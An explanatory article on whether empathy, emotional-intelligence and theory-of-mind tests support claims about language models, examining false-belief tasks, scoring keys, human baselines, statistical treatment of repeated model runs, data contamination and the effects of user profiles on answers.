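# Validity of empathy, emotional-intelligence and theory-of-mind benchmarks for language models

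## What the tests measure in people and what a score can support

Empathy, emotional-intelligence and theory-of-mind benchmarks are fixed sets of tasks, with rules for scoring the answers, that researchers use to measure how well a language model understands what people think and feel. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from very large amounts of text to continue a passage or answer a message. Many of the benchmark tasks began as psychological tests for young children, people with autism or schizophrenia, or adults in general.

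Language models now do well on many of these tests. Cautious readers conclude only that the models can solve this kind of puzzle, while others conclude that the models understand people, or even that they will treat people kindly. How strongly a score supports these broader conclusions depends first on what the tests measure in humans.

### Empathy, emotional intelligence and theory of mind

The everyday word "empathy" covers at least three things. Cognitive empathy is working out what another person feels or thinks. Affective empathy is feeling something in response to another's feeling, such as unease at a friend's fear. Empathic concern is being moved to care about another's welfare. They can occur separately. A nurse may recognize a patient's fear and want to help without feeling afraid, while an interrogator may recognize the same fear and use it. *Intersections and Divergences Between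 Empathizing and Mentalizing* recounts that the psychologist Mark Davis took empathy to have several dimensions and devised a questionnaire, the Interpersonal Reactivity Index, to measure them.

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires, intentions and feelings to others and to use these to predict what they will do. David Premack and Guy Woodruff coined the term in a 1978 paper on whether chimpanzees have this ability. Leslie (1994) gives the usual definition, which is predicting, explaining and interpreting behaviour in terms of mental states. Theory of mind overlaps almost completely with cognitive empathy.

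Psychologists have not agreed on what these terms mean. In *Defining key concepts for mental state attribution*, Quesque, Apperly and colleagues (2024) consulted 45 researchers from fields including neuroscience and philosophy, who did not unanimously agree on the definition of any term. About 85 percent supported replacing "cognitive empathy" with "mentalizing", which most of the panel already used as a synonym for theory of mind. A definition of empathy as the ability to experience another person's emotional state while keeping it distinct from one's own was accepted by 82.5 percent. By that definition, a multiple-choice test about other people's feelings does not measure empathy. Many studies of language models still use the older terms, so a study with "empathy" in its title may be about inference, feeling or care.

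Ability emotional intelligence is skill at perceiving, understanding and managing emotions, measured by problems with scored answers rather than questionnaires in which people rate themselves. In a typical item, the test-taker reads about a situation, such as a colleague who has just lost a promotion to a friend, and judges what the colleague probably feels or which response would help most. The scoring key, the rule for which answer counts as correct, may come from experts, a theory or majority opinion. The definition does not require the test-taker to feel anything or to care about the colleague.

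### Two false-belief stories

The best-known test of theory of mind is the false-belief task, in which people are given a story about a character who believes something untrue and then answer a question about what the character thinks or will do. Buttelmann (2014) distinguishes two types, one in which an object changes place and one in which a container holds something unexpected.

The Sally–Anne story is the standard example of the change of place. In *Does the autistic child have a "theory of mind"?*, Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith (1985) adapted it from an earlier puppet play by Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner. Sally puts a marble in her basket and goes out. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to a box. When Sally comes back, the experimenter asks where she will look for it. The basket matches Sally's belief, although the marble is now in the box. Baillargeon, Scott and He (2010) report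 that most three-year-olds point to the box, while children from about the age of four point to the basket.

Sally's belief has to be false because, if she had watched the move, a child could predict where she would search by thinking only about where the marble is. Bloom and German (2000), in *Two reasons to abandon the false belief task as a test of theory of mind*, trace this reasoning to Daniel Dennett and other commentators on the chimpanzee paper, who argued that a correct prediction is evidence of understanding belief only when the belief differs from the facts.

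Even then, a child who never noticed Anne move the marble will give the right answer, "basket", because that child thinks the marble is still there. The experimenter therefore adds control questions, asking where the marble is now and where Sally put it at the start. A child who answers "box" and "basket" to these, and says Sally will look in the basket, has followed the story and kept Sally's view separate from the facts. Controls matter for wrong answers too. When Perner, Leekam and Wimmer (1987), in *Three-year-olds' difficulty with false belief*, argued that three-year-olds lack a concept of false belief, they had to test whether the children instead forgot essential facts, did not grasp the normal expectations behind the mistake, or misunderstood the question.

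Another useful control is a true-belief version, in which Sally sees the move. A child or program that always names the place the object has left gets the standard story right but this one wrong.

The unexpected-contents story uses a tube of Smarties, a brand of chocolate sweets. Barreau and Morton (1999), in *Pulling smarties out of a bag*, describe how it begins. The experimenter shows a three-year-old the tube and asks what is in it, the child says "Smarties", and the experimenter opens it to reveal something else, such as a pencil. The experimenter then asks what the child had thought was inside, or what a friend who has not looked will think. Answering "Smarties" shows that the child can report a belief they now know to be false, while "a pencil" suggests that they are answering from what they now know. A control question asks what the tube really holds, since a child who never took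 in the pencil would also say "Smarties". Younger children typically get their own earlier belief wrong, so it is hard to explain their trouble with the Sally story only as a difficulty with other people's viewpoints.

Researchers give language models the same stories as text. For example, *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026) first asked each model what was actually true in a Sally–Anne story and then what the character believed.

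### Reliability and validity

A test score is useful only if it is reasonably stable and means what its users take it to mean. Psychologists call these requirements reliability and validity.

Reliability is the consistency of a measurement. Classical test theory, which Tsui, Wong and colleagues (2024), in *Reliability of Theory of Mind Tasks in Schizophrenia, ASD, and Nonclinical Populations*, use in their review of 90 studies, treats an observed score X as a true score T plus an error E. Reliability is then the share of the variance in observed scores that comes from real differences between people:

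X = T + E, reliability = Var(T) / Var(X)

Nobody can observe T, so researchers estimate the ratio indirectly. They check whether the items of a test agree with one another (internal consistency, usually measured with Cronbach's alpha), whether the same people get similar scores some weeks later, or whether two raters give the same marks. By a common rule of thumb, an alpha of 0.70 is satisfactory for early research and 0.80 is preferable for clinical work. *The Use of “Literary Fiction” to Promote Mentalizing Ability* reports an alpha of 0.74 for the cognitive scale of the Basic Empathy Scale, which has items such as "When someone is feeling down I can usually understand how they feel".

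The same test can be reliable in one group and unreliable in another because the formula divides by the differences among test-takers. The Hinting Task, in which people work out what a speaker means by an indirect remark, had a pooled alpha of 0.71 in samples with schizophrenia and 0.55 in samples without a diagnosis. Tsui and colleagues give ceiling effects as a likely reason, since little true variance remains to measure when many people score near the maximum.

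Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the trait or ability it is named after. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) apply the idea to language-model benchmarks and list several kinds of evidence for construct validity. Some of the examples below use the Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test, or Eyes test, in which people choose which of four words best describes what the person pictured is thinking or feeling, for each of 36 photographs of eyes.

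- Content validity: the tasks cover all the important parts of the ability. A questionnaire made up only of items like the one quoted above covers cognitive empathy and leaves out affective empathy and concern.
- Convergent validity: scores agree with scores on other tests of the same ability. The Eyes test and the Strange Stories, short tales of bluff and misunderstanding, correlate at only 0.089 on average across 27 samples, according to *Empirical Failures of the Claim That Autistic People Lack a Theory of Mind*.
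- Discriminant validity: scores do not mainly reflect some other ability. Eyes-test scores are strongly related to vocabulary, as *Sources of individual variability in a pragmatic reference game* notes, so a low scorer may simply not know the words.
- Criterion validity: scores predict an outcome outside the test. The Eyes test separates adults with an autism diagnosis from adults without one, according to *Do Adults with High Functioning Autism or Asperger Syndrome Differ in Empathy and Emotion Recognition?*

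The choice of criterion matters a good deal because a test that predicts a diagnosis may not predict how kindly someone treats other people. Sometimes the criterion is only another test. *Mentalizing difficulties are transdiagnostic* defends its three measures for schoolchildren by noting that false-belief scores at the start of primary school predict scores on those measures at the end. That is decent evidence that the tests track one developing skill, but it doesn't show how the children behave toward each other.

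### Doubts about the tests in people

Bloom and German argued against treating the false-belief task as the test of theory of mind, partly because passing it also takes other abilities. The child has to follow two characters, remember two locations, and understand that the question is where Sally *will* look, not where she should. The child also has to set aside what they know to be true, which three-year-olds find hard even when no beliefs are involved. In the false-photograph task, an experimenter photographs a scene, changes the scene, and asks what the photograph shows. Three-year-olds fail this too. Older autistic children pass it but still fail the Sally–Anne story, which suggests that their difficulty does concern beliefs. So three-year-olds and older autistic children can get the same score on the false-belief task for different reasons.

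The other reason is that children have a theory of mind well before they pass the standard task. Bloom and German cite an experiment by Daniela O'Neill in which two-year-olds saw someone put an attractive toy on a high shelf. When the children later asked a parent for help, they were more likely to name the toy and gesture towards where it was if the parent had not been there to see. They adjusted their requests to what the parent knew, at an age when nearly all children fail the task.

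Both points concern what can be concluded when someone fails the task. Bloom and German thought passing was much more informative, and wrote that it would be big news if a two-year-old or a chimpanzee passed.

Some critics question whether the tests require mental-state attribution at all. In *What Do Theory-of-Mind Tasks Actually Measure?*, Quesque and Rossetti (2020) concluded that most classic measures do not require test-takers to represent another person's mental state, and that some do not require them to represent any mental state. They proposed two criteria for such tests. First, passing should require more than a simpler process such as learned association. Second, test-takers should have to distinguish the other person's mental state from their own. *The theory of mind construct in adulthood* reports that false-belief tasks and the Strange Stories meet both criteria. Tsui and colleagues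 applied the criteria to 27 tasks and found that the Hinting Task met both, tests that use cartoons met only the first, and the Eyes test and tests with moving geometric shapes met neither. In the Eyes test, matching a word to a pair of eyes may require only recognising and sorting expressions.

This judgment is compatible with Bloom and German's, because children who have theory of mind may still fail the false-belief task, even if it is hard for a child to pass without it.

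The evidence for the Eyes test is weaker, although more than 1,500 studies have used it. Higgins, Savalei and colleagues (2025) report in *Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test Scores Demonstrate Poor Structural Properties* that the test's creators took photographs from magazines, wrote the answer choices themselves, and tried 40 candidate items on 225 people in Britain. They kept an item if at least half of the group chose the intended word and no more than a quarter chose any one wrong word. The correct answers therefore depend partly on that group's choices. In a study in China, fewer than 30 percent of participants chose the intended word for one item and more than 60 percent chose another, and the researchers changed the answer key.

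Higgins and colleagues then reanalysed nine datasets of between 558 and 9,267 people. If the test measures one ability, a single underlying factor should account for the pattern of right and wrong answers across the 36 items. Neither a one-factor model nor a model with separate factors for positive, negative and neutral expressions fitted any of the datasets well.

Murphy and Hall (2024) defended the Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test, arguing that its critics had confused poor reporting of validity evidence with poor validity and had given too little weight to evidence from outside the test. The critics rejected this argument in *Why most research based on the Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test* (2025). The defence has some support, because scores do reflect something stable about people. In the review by Tsui and colleagues, the scores of people without a diagnosis correlated at 0.71 across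 two occasions, and *Sources of individual variability in a pragmatic reference game* cites a correlation of 0.49 with another theory-of-mind test, the Short Story Task. But vocabulary is also stable, and the evidence so far does not settle how much of the score reflects vocabulary and how much reflects theory of mind.

### Why validation on people does not carry over to a model

Validity applies to an interpretation of scores from particular test-takers, so a test that supports an interpretation in one group may not support it in another. Higgins and colleagues cite guidance from the American Psychological Association that each study should, where possible, provide validity evidence from its own sample. Tsui and colleagues doubt that theory-of-mind tasks measure the same thing in the same way even in people with and without a diagnosis. Language models differ from the people in the original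 samples much more than any human group does.

A four-year-old who passes the Sally–Anne story has been following other people's gaze, joining in pretend play and guessing at speakers' intentions for years. A psychologist can therefore treat the result as one addition to a long record of related abilities. A language model's pass is harder to interpret because there is no such record, and the model may have some of the abilities that occur together in children without having the others.

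Unlike a child, a model may also have learned the answers from published research. Psychologists have repeatedly published the classic stories with the correct answers and explanations of why they are correct. De Haan and colleagues wrote new test items because the published versions might have been in the training data of newer models. This possibility weakens Bloom and German's argument that success is informative. A chimpanzee's success would be big news partly because it could not have learned the answers from published research.

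Tests for people leave out variations that people would find trivial. Bean and colleagues observe that an exam for humans is unlikely to repeat a question in several phrasings, whereas small changes in wording are known to affect language models. Someone writing a test only for children had little reason to check for such effects.

Reliability and validity coefficients from human studies also do not transfer to a single model, because they describe differences among many people and one model is one test-taker. With its "temperature" at zero, the setting that makes its output least random, a model will give nearly the same answers on every run. This looks like high test–retest reliability, but it is almost no evidence of how precisely the test measures anything. To learn whether Eyes-test scores correlate with vocabulary in models, researchers would have to test many models, preferably ones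 that do not share most of their training data.

Tsui and colleagues suggest that many theory-of-mind tasks detect impairment well but distinguish poorly between ordinary adults. A model with full marks on such a test has done as well as many healthy adults, but the test cannot show whether it is better than them.

None of this depends on what goes on inside a model. De Haan and colleagues treat acting as if one had a skill as equivalent to having it, which sensibly keeps questions about consciousness out of the matter. They add that it still makes sense to doubt a model's understanding if the doubt is based on its responses. The question is then how wide a range of behaviour a score can represent.

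### From a score to a claim about conduct

*An Argument-based Approach to Validation* (Kane, 1990) offers a method that can help a reader decide which evidence is missing between a model's score and a conclusion about how the model will behave. Kane complained that the literature on validity explained how to collect each kind of evidence but gave little help in choosing among them, which tempted testers to collect whatever was easiest. Kane proposed that testers first write out the "interpretive argument", meaning every inference and assumption that leads from the score to the conclusion. They then make a "validity argument", in which they examine how plausible each of those steps is and spend most of their effort on the least plausible ones.

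Suppose that a model answers 38 of 40 false-belief stories correctly, and that its developer concludes it will look after the interests of the people who use it. Written out, the reasoning has four steps:

1. From the score to skill on this test. This assumes that the scoring key is right and that the model worked the answers out instead of recalling them from its training data. If the claim is that the model matches people, the human scores must also come from a fair comparison.
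2. From skill on this test to skill in general. This assumes that the model would do as well with other stories, other wordings and small twists that people take in their stride.
3. From skill in general to use of the skill in action. This assumes that a model able to say where Sally will look will also notice, unprompted, that a user is mistaken about which file is the backup, and will change what it does accordingly.
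4. From use of the skill to a prosocial disposition, a stable tendency to act for others' good across situations, including when it is costly or unobserved. This assumes that the model puts what it infers about people to work on their behalf.

Each step needs its own evidence because showing that one holds doesn't show that the next does. Testing a model on another thousand false-belief stories might make the first step nearly certain but would not support the fourth, since a swindler needs to understand other people as much as a nurse does. Someone who is 80 percent confident in each step, given the steps before it, should be only about 41 percent confident in the whole argument (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.41). The conclusion may still be true if a step fails. For example, the model may treat people well because its developers trained it to, but the evidence for that would have to come from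 something other than the score.

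## Checking scores on emotional-intelligence tests

Chatbots have outscored people on emotional-intelligence tests since 2023, but whether those scores reflect skill on the tests needs close checking. ChatGPT (version 3.5) beat the population average on the Levels of Emotional Awareness Scale (LEAS), in which people write how the characters in short scenes would feel. *Capacity of Generative AI to Interpret Human Emotions* reports that ChatGPT-4 and Google's Bard each scored 97 on it, against French norms of about 56 for men and 59 for women. LEAS scorers give credit for specific and varied emotion words, which suits a fluent writer. *The Emotional Intelligence of the GPT-4 Large Language Model* examined GPT-4 on the Mayer-Salovey-Caruso Emotional Intelligence Test (MSCEIT), the dominant test in research on emotional intelligence as an ability. In 2024 Justin Mittelstädt and colleagues reported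 that three of five chatbots did better than a group of 276 people at proposing suitable behaviour in social situations. All these tests have scored answers, unlike studies in which readers rate a chatbot's replies for empathy or a model rates itself.

### Six models and five tests

In *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025) gave five published tests to ChatGPT-4, ChatGPT-o1, Copilot 365, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3. They ran the tests in December 2024 and January 2025, and each model took each test ten times, in separate conversations. The models averaged 81 percent, compared with 56 percent for the people in the studies that originally validated the tests. Every model's average was more than one standard deviation above the human mean.

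Two of the tests are about understanding emotions and three are about managing them:

- Situational Test of Emotional Understanding (STEU), 42 items: which emotion a person in a short scene most likely feels.
- Geneva Emotion Knowledge Test (GEMOK-Blends), 20 items: which pair of emotions fits a longer description.
- Situational Test of Emotion Management (STEM), 44 items: which of four actions would be most effective for the person described.
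- Geneva Emotional Competence Test (GECo), Regulation part, 28 items: which two of four thoughts the test-taker would have in an upsetting situation at work.
- GECo, Management part, 20 items: what the test-taker would do when a colleague or client is upset.

In the second part of the study, ChatGPT-4 wrote a new version of each test. Schlegel and colleagues then gave the original and new versions to 467 people recruited through Prolific, a website for paid study participants. This produced a second set of human scores on the original tests, but the headline comparison doesn't include those scores.

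| Test | Six models | Original human sample | Prolific sample | Choosing at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STEU | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.63 (short form) | 0.20 |
| GEMOK-Blends | 0.85 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.20 |
| STEM | 0.78 | 0.52 | 0.69 (short form) | 0.25 |
| GECo Regulation | 0.86 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| GECo Management | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.54 | 0.20 |

### What counts as a correct answer

One STEU item reads, "A supervisor who is unpleasant to work for leaves Alfonso's work." Test-takers choose whether Alfonso most likely feels joy, hope, regret, relief or sadness. The correct answer is relief. In *New Approaches to Measuring Emotional Intelligence*, MacCann (2006) derived the items and the key from a theory by the psychologist Ira Roseman, not from a panel's votes. In Roseman's theory, each emotion follows from how a person appraises an event, and relief follows when something unwanted stops or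 becomes less likely, as when Alfonso's supervisor leaves. Test-takers who choose joy get no credit, although plenty of people would feel it.

In another item, Kevin unexpectedly learns that he will be promoted. The correct answer is joy. Pride is scored as wrong because, in this test, it applies only to goals that people reach by their own actions. But employers usually promote people for something they did, so pride is a defensible answer. Austin (2010), in *Measurement of ability emotional intelligence*, pointed out that the STEU's answers are correct within Roseman's model and that nobody can verify them objectively.

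A high STEU score therefore shows agreement with a published theory. This is still informative about people, since few test-takers have read Roseman and most must work out their answers some other way. Austin found that students with higher STEU scores were somewhat better at naming the main emotion in blended photographs of faces (a correlation of 0.30) and had larger vocabularies (0.32). A language model may have read a good deal of appraisal theory and has a very large vocabulary, so it could reach the same score in a way that most of the students could not.

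Experts supplied the answer key for the STEM. MacCann's *What are the Optimum Test Development Decisions for Making Situational Judgment Tests* describes how 12 experts picked the best response to each situation and six experts separately rated how effective every response would be. *ASSESSING EI*, the test's published supplement, gives the results for each item. In one item, Surbhi starts a job where nobody is particularly friendly. Ten of the 12 experts thought he should make an effort to talk to people, and the other two thought he should concentrate on his work.

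The experts agreed less on other items. In one item, a junior employee accuses Teo of causing an equipment malfunction. Half of the first panel said he should ignore the accusation, and half said he should explain that it was not his fault. The second panel gave its highest rating to learning more about the equipment, which nobody on the first panel had chosen. On six of the 44 items, no answer received more than half of the 12 votes.

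Averaged over all 44 items, the most popular answer got 73 percent of the experts' votes, so the average panel member would score 73 percent on a right-or-wrong key made from the panel's most popular answers. The models scored 78 percent, which puts them closer to the expert consensus than a typical expert. This may reflect good judgment, since the majority's answer is often better than an individual member's. But training to predict what people write would be expected to produce the same result, and the score alone cannot distinguish between these explanations.

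The problem is worse with a consensus key, in which the correct answer is whatever most people chose, because someone who understands a situation better than the majority loses points. The MSCEIT can be scored by consensus or by expert opinion, and Austin notes that the two sets of scores correlate at 0.93 to 0.98. When MacCann compared five scoring methods on a test of dependability, consensus scores fit a single underlying trait worst.

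Across 105 items, Schlegel and colleagues found a correlation of 0.46 between the share of people who answered an item correctly and the share of correct answers from the models, so items that were hard for people tended to be hard for models too. They suggest that people and models use the cues in the text similarly. Disputable answer keys could produce the same pattern, though, because people and models would both miss an item whose official answer is no better than the alternatives.

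### The human baseline

The original human scores come from articles published between 2008 and 2019. The STEM sample was 112 Australian undergraduates from the STEU sample of 200, which had an average age of 21. The GEMOK sample was 180 online workers, and the GECo samples were students and university staff. None of these groups represents adults in general.

Other human groups scored higher. The Prolific participants averaged 62 percent across the five tests, which reduces the models' lead from 25 points to 19. On the full STEU, Austin's British students averaged 28.46 out of 42, or 68 percent. The six models lead them by 10 points, and ChatGPT-4, with 72 percent, leads by only four.

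On the STEM, the students' 0.52 and the models' 0.78 may not even be on the same scale. The supplement gives each answer a weight equal to the share of experts who chose it, so the best answer for Surbhi earns 0.83 instead of 1. Under this rule a perfect test-taker would average about 0.73. ChatGPT-o1 scored 0.83, which is impossible under the weights, so the models' answers must have counted simply as right or wrong. Schlegel and colleagues describe the STEM as a right-or-wrong test throughout, but there are signs that the students' mean is a weighted score:

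- Leckie, MacCann and Double (2026), in *Metacognitive Monitoring Predicts and Enhances Emotion Management Knowledge*, used the weights on the 18-item short form and got a mean of 10.14, or 0.56. Schlegel and colleagues scored the same short form right or wrong and got 0.69. Both groups recruited through Prolific.
- The students' scores had a standard deviation of only 0.07. MacCann gives a reliability of 0.68 for these 112 students. With that reliability, 44 right-or-wrong items would normally produce a standard deviation of 0.10 or more.

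Neither sign proves that the 0.52 is a weighted score, but the original data would show whether it is. If so, the students earned about 71 percent of the available points, and the models' true lead on the STEM is probably under 10 points instead of 26. Right-or-wrong results from other samples are consistent with this. In *Self-Reported Levels of Personality Functioning from the Operationalized Psychodynamic Diagnosis (OPD) System*, people solved 63 percent of a 20-item German version.

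In *Validity evidence for the situational judgment test paradigm in emotional intelligence measurement*, Libbrecht and Lievens (2012) used a third rule, scoring each answer by the average rating the experts gave it. A reader therefore has to check which rule produced a human mean for the STEM before comparing it with a model's score.

The instructions also matter. On the STEM, people choose the most effective action, but on the GECo Management test they choose what they *would* do, which *Personality Traits and Cognitive Abilities in Conflict Management* calls a measure of typical performance. Schlegel and colleagues say they gave the models the original instructions, which they summarize as choosing the correct option. If the models took this as a request for the best answer, their answers reflected what they knew, while people's answers described their habits. MacCann warns that the two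 kinds of instruction measure very different things even when the items are identical. Answers about what people would do are more closely related to personality, while answers about what they should do are more closely related to intelligence.

People's GECo Regulation scores look very much like reports of how they usually react. In one item, a boss complains that the test-taker neglected other projects while finishing an important one. Two of the four possible thoughts are healthy, such as remembering the client's praise, and two are unhealthy, such as concluding that the boss is always unfair. Test-takers pick two thoughts and get half a point for each healthy one. Random choices would average 0.50, and people averaged 0.56 in one sample and 0.54 in the other. Many of them probably admitted that they would blame the boss, since it is hard to believe that adults can barely tell the healthy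 thoughts from the unhealthy ones. A model, which has no such habits to report, scored 0.86.

A small change in procedure may change the average human score. Leckie and colleagues asked a randomly chosen half of 200 people to rate their confidence after each STEM item. This group averaged 10.96 out of 18, and the others averaged 10.33. The difference was only just statistically significant (p = 0.046), so the experiment needs repeating, but it suggests that ordinary test-takers do not always give their best answer.

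Despite these objections, the models probably do beat the average person on written emotion problems. On GEMOK-Blends and the STEU, where people and models both judged what someone else was feeling, the models led every human sample by 10 to 18 points. The headline lead of 25 points is much less certain.

### Sixty runs counted as sixty test-takers

For the STEM, Schlegel and colleagues report a difference of 0.26 between models and students, with t(170) = 25.48 and d = 4.08. The *t* statistic compares a difference with the uncertainty around it. The 170 is the degrees of freedom, which for this test is the number of cases in both groups minus two. There were 112 students and 112 + 60 − 2 = 170, so the analysis treated 60 runs of six models as 60 separate test-takers.

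Ten students differ in upbringing and knowledge, but ten runs of Claude 3.5 Haiku use the same knowledge and vary only because the program picks its words with some randomness. Repeating the test shows how consistent Haiku is, but adds no information about how models in general perform.

Counting each model once gives six averages on the STEM, which range from 0.75 to 0.83 with a standard deviation of about 0.03. The same formula gives a *t* of about 9.0 with 116 degrees of freedom, and the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference widens from roughly 0.24–0.28 to roughly 0.20–0.32. On GEMOK-Blends the change is larger, and *t* falls from 7.6 to about 2.4. The formula assumes that scores vary as much among models as among people. They plainly vary less among models, and a version without that assumption gives a higher *t* on both tests. The direction of the result therefore holds,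 but the estimate is much less precise than the published figures imply.

Even counting the models as six separate test-takers may be too many, because ChatGPT-4, ChatGPT-o1 and Copilot all use models from OpenAI. Schlegel and colleagues also found that the six models agreed closely across the items (an intraclass correlation of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement). They had preregistered only a single run of ChatGPT-4 on each test, and added the other models and the repeated runs later.

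The effect size, d, has a different fault. It is the difference between two averages divided by a standard deviation, which here combines the spread among students (0.07) and the spread among runs (0.05):

s = √[(111 × 0.07² + 59 × 0.05²) / 170] ≈ 0.064

d = (0.78 − 0.52) / 0.064 ≈ 4.08

The 4.08 can't be interpreted like an effect size from a comparison of two groups of people. In those comparisons, psychologists divide by a standard deviation that describes how much people differ. By convention 0.8 is a large effect, and at 4.08 almost nobody in the lower group would reach the average of the higher one. The 0.05 in this formula mostly reflects randomness within models and small differences between them, and human comparisons don't divide by anything similar.

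The result also depends on how many times the researchers ran each model. If they had run each one 100 times instead of ten, *t* would have risen from 25 to about 47 and d from 4.1 to about 4.9, even with the same averages and spreads.

Dividing the models' lead by the human standard deviation alone would be more useful. This gives 3.7 for the 112 students, whose spread is suspiciously small, and about 0.6 for the Prolific sample, which had a mean of 0.69 and a standard deviation of 0.14. The 0.6 is rough because the models took the long form and the Prolific participants took the short one. Still, the 4.08 reported as the models' advantage in emotion management is about six times larger than another defensible comparison from the same article.

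Most readers want to know about one particular model, and for that purpose the number of items matters more than the number of runs. GECo Management has 20 items, so each is worth 0.05 of the score. DeepSeek V3 scored 0.85 in all ten runs, which is 17 correct answers out of 20.

### Items that anyone can look up

The public supplement to the STEU and STEM contains every item, marks the correct answers to the STEU and lists the experts' votes for the STEM. The GEMOK-Blends items are on a publisher's website. Any of the six models could have been trained on these pages.

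The scores give some reason to doubt that memorization explains everything. Models that had memorized the answer keys should have scored close to 1 on the STEU and STEM, but the tested models scored 0.78 on both. They did better, at 0.86, on GECo Regulation, whose copyrighted items Schlegel and colleagues could not print in full. This is weak evidence, because the tests differ in difficulty and random guessing scores 0.5 on GECo Regulation. A model could also have learned from the many discussions of these tests and the theories behind them without memorizing any item.

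The researchers addressed this problem in the second part of their study. They gave ChatGPT-4 the correct answers to the items it had missed, then had it write new scenarios, answer options and keys for all five tests. To check that it was not rewording the old items, they had 434 people rate how similar the new scenarios were to the old ones on a seven-point scale. Of the 105 new scenarios, 13 scored 5 or higher against at least one original. One of these, about a promotion that goes to a less experienced colleague, closely resembled an existing item. Most of the others shared only a setting, such as a child's public performance. The researchers reasonably concluded that ChatGPT-4 had not simply paraphrased the tests.

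The 467 Prolific participants then took both versions, in groups of 90 to 97 for each test. Average difficulty was statistically equivalent, with 62 percent correct on the original items and 63 percent on the new ones. The averages match partly because differences on individual tests offset each other. Scores rose from 69 percent on the old STEM to 93 percent on the new one, but fell from 68 percent on the old GEMOK-Blends to 47 percent on the new one.

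Difficulty was also the only property on which the researchers could show that the new and original tests were equivalent. Participants sorted the new scenarios into slightly fewer categories, which suggests less variety. The original short form of the STEU already had a poor reliability of 0.41, and the new version's was only 0.11. Scores on the new tests correlated a little less with another emotional-intelligence test (0.24 on average, against 0.32 for the originals), although the difference was not statistically significant. *Can Large Language Models reason about emotions like humans?*, the researchers' post about the study for a wider public, describes the new tests more favorably, as similar to the originals in difficulty, reliability and validity.

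The correlation between people's scores on the old and new versions, which matters most for the question of memory, averaged 0.46 and ranged from 0.27 for GEMOK-Blends to 0.74 for GECo Regulation. If ChatGPT-4 had written nonsense answer keys, people who did well on the original tests would have had no advantage on the new ones. It evidently knows enough about emotions to write items that measure something related, which it could not have done by copying alone.

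However, only people answered the new items, so the experiment doesn't show how well any model does on problems it has never seen. Testing ChatGPT-4 on them wouldn't have shown this either, because it would have been graded against its own answers. A direct check would compare models' scores on the published items with their scores on new items written by people, with an answer key fixed before any model saw them.

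### The same questions with a user profile

Each model's scores varied little within the study, with a standard deviation across its ten runs of at most 0.07 on every test. Schlegel and colleagues argue from this kind of consistency that a system like ChatGPT-4 can deliver its best performance in every interaction, unlike people, who have moods and get tired.

Ten runs of the same prompt can't show how a model will answer in real conversations, which differ from one another. Many assistants now store facts about their users and add them to the prompt. Fang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Personalization Trap*, tested whether such facts change the answers to the STEU. They wrote two versions of each of 30 personal profiles, one describing someone with money and good connections and the other someone facing economic or social barriers. They put a profile in the system prompt, the standing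 instructions that a model receives before the user's message, and then gave 15 models the usual STEU questions.

The profile describes the user, and the questions are about somebody else, so the right answers should not depend on the profile. To be safe, Fang and colleagues asked nine annotators to flag any question whose answer might reasonably depend on a person's background, and dropped nine questions, leaving 33.

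Performance changed significantly in 11 of the 15 models, nearly always for the worse. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a newer model than those in the 2025 comparison, answered 91 percent correctly without a user profile, 80 percent with an advantaged user's profile and 77 percent with a disadvantaged user's. Llama 3.2 90B's score fell from 85 percent to 65 and 62 percent, respectively. Ministral 8B's score barely changed, and GPT-OSS 20B's rose from 64 percent to about 70.

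Most of the drop in scores occurred with both advantaged and disadvantaged user profiles, and any long, irrelevant text might have caused some of it. The gap between the two kinds of profile, about three points for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and five for DeepSeek-R1, is better evidence that the model was using the information about the user. Fang and colleagues read the written reasoning behind wrong answers and found that most of the reasoning models had applied the user's circumstances to a question about someone else.

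The smaller differences deserve caution. DeepSeek-V3's score fell from 69.7 percent to 69.0 percent with an advantaged profile, and Fang and colleagues mark the change as significant. One question out of 33 is worth about three percentage points, so the average change was about a quarter of a question. As with the 60 runs, the significance depends on what the researchers counted as a separate case.

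They also turned the STEM into requests for advice. The model answered a user who was anxious about their own presentation, for example, instead of judging what Alex should do about one. Three models took this version, with user profiles that varied by gender, age, religion and ethnicity. By the experts' ranking of the options, Claude 3.7 gave significantly worse advice to women and non-binary users than to men, while a small Qwen model gave women and non-binary users better advice. Since the direction of the difference varies by model, a developer would have to test each one.

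Even without profiles, two of the models scored lower on the STEU than they had in Schlegel and colleagues' study. Claude 3.5 Haiku fell from 77 to 69 percent, and DeepSeek V3 from 81 to 70 percent. Dropping nine questions cannot explain all of DeepSeek's fall, because even if it had answered all nine correctly in the first study, it would still have scored about 76 percent on the others. The rest of the fall presumably comes from the wording of the prompt, the settings or the exact version of the model. A difference of this size equals the models' lead over Austin's students.

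Schlegel and colleagues acknowledge much of this uncertainty. They note that minor changes to a prompt can disrupt a model's performance, and that their test scenes are tidier than real conversations, where feelings are often ambiguous and much of the meaning is implied. The tests come from Australia and Switzerland, and an answer that is correct there may be wrong elsewhere. Their main claim is also narrower than the title suggests, namely that the models' answers are consistent with accurate knowledge of emotions and how to manage them, which they equate with cognitive empathy. They leave open whether a model could feel anything in response to another person.

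## Checking ratings of empathic replies

Unlike an emotional-intelligence test, a message to a friend in distress has no answer key. To compare models with people at writing such messages, researchers collect replies from both and ask readers how empathic or compassionate each reply is. Readers nearly always rate the models' replies higher. *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) cites one review in which all 19 effect sizes favoured the models, by about half a standard deviation on average, and another in which 13 of 15 studies favoured them.

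Readers like the replies that models write to people who are upset, but it is less clear that this shows cognitive empathy. A reader sees only the reply and has to guess how well its writer understood the other person. Models' replies could also be rated above human ones because they are longer, because they follow a familiar formula, or because the human writers made little effort.

### Physicians, crisis responders and chatbots

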